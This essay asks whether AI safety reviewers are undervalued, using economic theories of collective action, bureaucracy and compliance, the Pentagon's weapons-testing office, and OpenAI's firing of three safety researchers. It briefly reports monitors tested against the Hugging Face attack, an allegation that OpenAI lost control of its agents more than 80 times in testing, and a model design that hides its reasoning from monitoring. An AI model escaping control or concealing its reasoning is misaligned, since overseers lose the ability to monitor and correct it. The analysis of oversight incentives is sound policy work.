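The first two premises draw on the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which argues that large groups are bad at defending their shared interests. Each member gets only a tiny share of what the group wins, so the work is rarely worth it for any of them, and they all hope somebody else will do it. Each member of a small group has more at stake, so they are more likely to act.

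In the worked example, holding a release after a warning costs $100 million and averts an average of $678 million in losses. If 1,000 employees and investors bear the cost and 300 million people share the benefit, each employee or investor loses $100,000 and each beneficiary gains about $2.26. The employees and investors will argue against the hold at the release meeting, which the beneficiaries won't know about.

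Olson was writing about groups such as unions and farm lobbies. AI Brief (2026), a commentary with no named author, briefly applies his idea to AI companies, arguing that managers and shareholders bear the risk of going too slowly, while a larger and less powerful group bears the risk of going too fast. No published text seems to make the full argument about AI developers, so the five steps above combine Olson's theory with research on prevention and regulation.

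There is some evidence that launch dates take priority over safety warnings. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI staff warned that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time, according to a letter from 20 House Democrats that cites The New York Times. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter did not mention these warnings.

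But the costs of a constraint can be as widely spread as its benefits. A student who would have learned chemistry from a delayed model doesn't know what she missed, and she has no lobby. Olson's theory also probably describes the months before an incident better than the months after one, because an incident can rouse people who were paying no attention, and its victim may be easy to identify and able to complain, as Hugging Face was. Within four months of the attack, members of Congress had demanded answers from OpenAI and California had sued it.

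### Does anyone get credit for prevention?

The best-known evidence that people don't reward prevention comes from American elections. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in each county. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevents about $15 of future damage.

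The $15 figure is a statistical estimate, not an experimental result. Voters may also be sensible to withhold credit, since they can't easily tell a useful flood barrier from a wasteful one. Employers can judge better because they can read a reviewer's reports and ask what would have happened if she had found nothing, though they don't always do so.

Nelson Repenning and John Sterman studied this problem inside companies. Their article, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), takes its title from a complaint they heard from a manager. It describes a trap in which cutting back on prevention appears to work at first.

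An AI testing team could fall into the same trap. Imagine a tester who spends 30 hours a week running tests and 10 hours maintaining the test systems. Her manager wants more results before a launch, so she drops the maintenance and tests for 40 hours. Output rises by a third, which pleases the manager. Six months later, the neglected systems break so often that she spends 15 hours a week on repairs, leaving 25 for testing and no time for maintenance. The delay makes the cause hard to see, so her manager may conclude that she has become lazy. Colleagues who fix a broken test at midnight will get more praise than anyone who prevents tests from breaking.

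Repenning and Sterman relied on case studies and simulations, so they could show how the trap works but not how common it is. They also found that companies could escape it. At a BP oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, staff played a board game developed at DuPont that let them see the long-run effects of maintenance. The refinery then did more preventive work and had fewer breakdowns.

People who prevent harm can also get credit when others see that harm happen elsewhere. In the early 1960s, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. It turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of babies. President Kennedy gave Kelsey an award in 1962, and Congress strengthened the FDA's powers the same year. If every country had rejected the drug, few people would have heard of her.

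An AI developer can sometimes make this kind of comparison by replaying an old incident with new safeguards. Constantin reports that when OpenAI did this with the Hugging Face attack, its new monitors raised the alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. The people who built the monitors can therefore point to a harm their work would have prevented. But they already knew about the attack when they built the monitors, so the monitors may do worse on new attacks.

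### Reviewers with too much money or too much caution

Other economists predict almost the opposite. William Niskanen argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that government offices tend to grow too large. The head of an office wants a bigger budget because it brings status, staff and influence. She also knows what the work costs, while the legislature that pays for it doesn't. She can therefore offer the legislature a large programme or nothing, and it will accept as long as the programme is worth at least what it costs.

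In Niskanen's simplest case, the office grows to twice the best size. Say a reviewer costs $500,000 a year. The first one prevents $1 million of harm, and each one after that prevents $50,000 less than the one before. The eleventh prevents $500,000 of harm, which just covers her cost, so the best number is 10 or 11.

| Reviewers | Harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $7.75 million | $5 million | $2.75 million |
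| 11 | $8.25 million | $5.5 million | $2.75 million |
| 21 | $10.5 million | $10.5 million | $0 |

If a legislature had to choose between 21 reviewers and none, it would have no reason to refuse the 21, even though the last one prevents nothing. The review office would be worth having, but cutting it in half would still be worthwhile.

Real legislatures can usually bargain harder than this, and Niskanen later revised his theory to say that officials care mainly about the part of the budget they can spend as they like. But the problem he identified could easily arise in AI safety, where reviewers know much more than their funders about how many tests a model needs, so funders may pay for redundant ones.

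Sam Peltzman's objection is about how reviewers use their power, not how much money they get. If the FDA approves a drug that kills people, newspapers can name the victims, but patients who die because it delayed a drug are unlikely to know that the drug could have saved them. A reviewer who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for another trial.

After thalidomide, Congress passed a law requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. The number of new drugs fell by more than half. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Peltzman estimated that patients lost far more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones, and compared the net loss to a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions. Critics replied that the number had begun to fall before the law, and that it also fell in other countries.

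Later research supports parts of Peltzman's argument, but not the idea that reviewers are always too cautious. In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), Daniel Carpenter found that the FDA worked faster on drugs for diseases with wealthy patient organisations and heavy media coverage. So reviewers respond to the harm from delay when somebody makes it visible.

Drug reviewers can also be pushed into approving drugs too quickly. Since 1992, drug companies have helped pay for the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency has had to meet deadlines. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter et al., 2012) found that the agency approved many drugs just before the deadline, and that those drugs had more safety problems later.

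Whether the FDA is too strict seems to depend on the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat compared the harm from approving a useless drug with the harm from rejecting a good one. The usual standard gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of approval. They calculated that the best figure was 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, so the usual standard was too strict for the first and too lenient for the second. An AI reviewer who applied one standard to every model could likewise be too strict about a homework tutor and too lenient about a model that designs proteins.

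### Paying for review that constrains nobody

Companies may also spend a lot on review without wanting it to constrain them. Eckstein and Shapira's *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024) examines the lawyers, accountants and consultants whom companies hire to prevent or investigate wrongdoing. It cites an estimate that heavily regulated companies spend about 15% to 20% of their operating costs on governance, risk and compliance. One drug company that had offered kickbacks to doctors paid an outside lawyer up to $52 million to monitor it.

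Eckstein and Shapira argue that neither side of these deals necessarily wants a strict review. A manager whose pay depends on today's share price may not want an adviser to stop a profitable practice, and certainly doesn't want an investigation to trace the blame to her. The adviser wants the company's next contract. Both still want outsiders to think the adviser is strict, because prosecutors and investors give companies credit for hiring someone with a good reputation.

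If something goes wrong, the manager can say she relied on expert advice, and the adviser can say he relied on what she told him. In effect, she has spent the shareholders' money on an excuse for herself. Advisers rarely face consequences for their failures either. People who sue them generally have to show that they acted in bad faith, which is hard to do without internal documents, and the managers who have those documents don't want a fight that would make the documents public.

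Eckstein and Shapira acknowledge that breaking the rules can be profitable for shareholders as well as managers. In that case, both may prefer a lenient adviser, and outsiders bear the harm. Better corporate governance wouldn't prevent this harm, since the shareholders would be getting what they want.

This is a legal argument about incentives, not a measurement of how often advisers look away. Some companies surely want to find their own problems, and even a good adviser can't stop a determined fraud. Still, the argument implies that a large budget can't show that a company values being constrained. The White House accord requires AI developers to hire outside auditors, and ITPro notes that OpenAI presented its four new assessors partly as a way to meet that commitment. A developer that only wanted something to show the government would also hire respected auditors.

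Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Such a high price wouldn't show that developers value outside checks, because Goodfire's debugging methods would be valuable even to a developer that had no interest in being checked.

One can distinguish real review from an excuse by looking at what the auditor is free to do. Eckstein and Shapira want prosecutors to stop giving companies credit for hiring experts unless the experts can be sued or at least have to be open about their work. They would cap the damages to avoid scaring advisers away. An AI auditor who can publish an unwelcome finding, or explain in public what the developer removed, is less useful as an excuse.

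### Who pays, who gets blamed and who can block?

These theories disagree mainly because they describe reviewers in different positions.

| Theory | Who pays for the review? | Who gets blamed? | Can the reviewer block? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The argument from Olson | The people under review | The reviewer, for delay | No | Too little money and authority |
| Niskanen | A legislature that can't check the cost | Hardly anyone, for waste | Either | Too much money |
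| Peltzman | Taxpayers, and later drug companies too | The reviewer, for visible harm | Yes | Too much caution |
| Eckstein and Shapira | Managers, with shareholders' money | Nobody, since each side blames the other | Usually not | High spending, little constraint |

Blame can change a decision even when everyone agrees on the facts. In the worked example, a repair averts 80% of a $5 billion loss and a hold costs $100 million, so holding the model is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 2.5%. A government official who would get all the blame for a disaster but only a tenth of the blame for a delay would hold any model with more than a 0.25% chance of a fault. Even after a clean review, the chance is still about 1.1%, so she would keep asking for more tests.

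A product manager has the opposite problem if she gets all the blame for the delay and only a tenth of the blame for the disaster. She would hold a model only if the chance of a fault were above 25%. After a warning, the chance is about 17%, so she would release every model the reviewer warned about.

Most reviewers at AI companies seem closest to the first row of the table, because their employer pays them and executives with a launch date to meet can overrule them. Auditors whom developers choose and pay are closer to the last row, though METR fits that row poorly because it refuses developers' money and has the right to publish. California's proposed power to shut down a dangerous model would put an official in the position Peltzman described. The official might be too cautious, or might not be cautious enough if a developer losing millions of dollars a day made the delay very visible.

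Companies could undervalue their internal safety reviewers while a regulator is overcautious. In that case, giving the reviewers more power would help, but giving the regulator more would do harm. High pay also doesn't guarantee authority, since a developer could pay its safety testers very well and still ignore what they tell it.

The law can change some of these incentives. When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required its directors to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, not the financial interests of stockholders, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). In principle, this removes one of the main reasons to overrule a reviewer. But the requirement applies to directors, and people several levels below them make most decisions about a reviewer's budget and career.

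It's also hard for outsiders to tell whether directors follow such a rule. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked whether the company or its board had rejected any recommendations from the board's safety committee. A list of the committee's recommendations and what happened to each would be better evidence of its authority than its formal powers are.

A lawsuit can make a developer pay for harm that others would otherwise bear. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that the attack on Hugging Face resulted from a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants a court to make the company give up any profits from the practices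 it calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims. If the state wins, reviewers at every developer will have a stronger case for a bigger budget.

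### The Pentagon's weapons-testing office

The Pentagon's weapons-testing office is a good test of these theories because it has strong legal protection and powerful opponents. Congress created it in 1983 to check whether new weapons work under realistic combat conditions. The Senate must approve its director, who reports to both the secretary of defence and Congress. The office approves test plans and reports on the results before a major weapon goes into full production, but it can't stop the Pentagon from buying the weapon.

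Olson would expect such an office to struggle, because a bad report can hurt the manufacturer, the officers running the programme and members of Congress with a factory in their district. The soldiers who will use the weapon ten years later have no say. Yet the office lasted for more than 40 years, probably because Congress wanted its own source of information about what the Pentagon was buying.

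Defence officials had complained that the office's demands made programmes slower and more expensive. GAO investigated these complaints in *DOD Operational Testing* (2015). Of more than 450 programmes that the office oversaw from 2010 to 2014, only about 40 had a significant dispute with it, and GAO found that its oversight had caused limited cost increases and delays. This is evidence that the office was not a serious obstacle. GAO did not try to measure how many bad weapons the office had improved, so its report can't show that the office was the right size.

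In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found that the office did redundant and non-essential work, which the law didn't require and which made it harder to get weapons to troops quickly. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. CNN reported that the cuts followed concerns inside the Pentagon about the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile-defence project. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that the smaller office might be unable to oversee important programmes properly.

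Hegseth's explanation fits Niskanen's theory, in which an office can be useful and still have twice as many people as it needs. The reported concerns about Golden Dome fit the argument that people under review will weaken their reviewers if they can. Both explanations could be partly true. GAO's findings make the complaint about delay less convincing, but they were ten years old by then and didn't cover redundant work.

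The saving is small compared with spending on the equipment the office checks. The Pentagon asked for about $310 billion to develop and buy equipment in 2025, so $300 million is roughly 0.1% of that. The lost work would have paid for itself if it had made the equipment even 0.1% more valuable. But an office that cut the least useful half of its work would lose much less than half its value.

After the cuts, the office still had to report to Congress. Unless it dropped some programmes, each remaining employee had to cover about twice as much work. The savings began at once, but a fault that nobody tested for could take years to appear in combat. To learn the effect of the cuts sooner, GAO could compare programmes that lost most of their oversight with similar ones that kept it, and count the faults found in each group before and after production began.

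### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's contact for it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

The dispute began with a leak. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR investigate the attack. The most detailed account, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, says that OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt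 to disappear. A week later the company called all three into separate, simultaneous meetings and fired them.

OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. Its statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described. The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, though this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

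The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to reporters. They say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had done wrong, and they describe different explanations:

- Korbak says he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, he says he believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.
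- Balesni says OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety groups. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal that developers should avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says he had permission to discuss it and had removed company secrets.
- Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier, and says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. The spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

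There had also been friction over METR's access. Mia Glaese, who leads safety research at OpenAI, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak had argued inside the company that METR wouldn't see enough. An AI developer has good reasons to guard its designs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that weeks before the dismissals, police had arrested a man for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. It adds that in 2024 the company fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak, which he also disputed.

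If the researchers are right, this is a clear example of the people under review harming a reviewer's career. If OpenAI is right, it enforced a rule it would have enforced against anyone. The public evidence fits both accounts, and it also fits a botched investigation. Balesni said part of him wished it were "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

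Even a full account of the facts would reveal little about whether reviewers in general are undervalued. Three dismissals at one company can't show how often developers punish reviewers or how often they promote them, and promotions rarely make the news. Suppose that disputes like this one happen at 30% of companies that undervalue their reviewers and 20% of companies that don't. Someone who had thought the two kinds of company equally likely should then raise her estimate that OpenAI undervalues its reviewers only from 50% to 60%.

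OpenAI's next steps are also mixed evidence. The three feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. Six weeks later, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR, though one that gave it less access than Altman had promised in September. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it agreed with the three former employees' recommendations on outside evaluators and on keeping models' reasoning visible.

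An independent investigator could check whether OpenAI treated safety staff more harshly by comparing the three with other employees who had used Signal for work or opened messages they shouldn't have. The company's explanation would look much weaker if it had usually given those employees a warning, and the researchers' suspicions would look much weaker if it had usually fired them.

The dismissals could reduce the value of review, whatever OpenAI's motives were. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders, and Wang worries that staff won't tell auditors what is really happening. OpenAI says it encourages such discussions and has never fired anyone for raising a concern. An anonymous survey, like the ones of Boeing's safety staff, could show how many employees believe the company.
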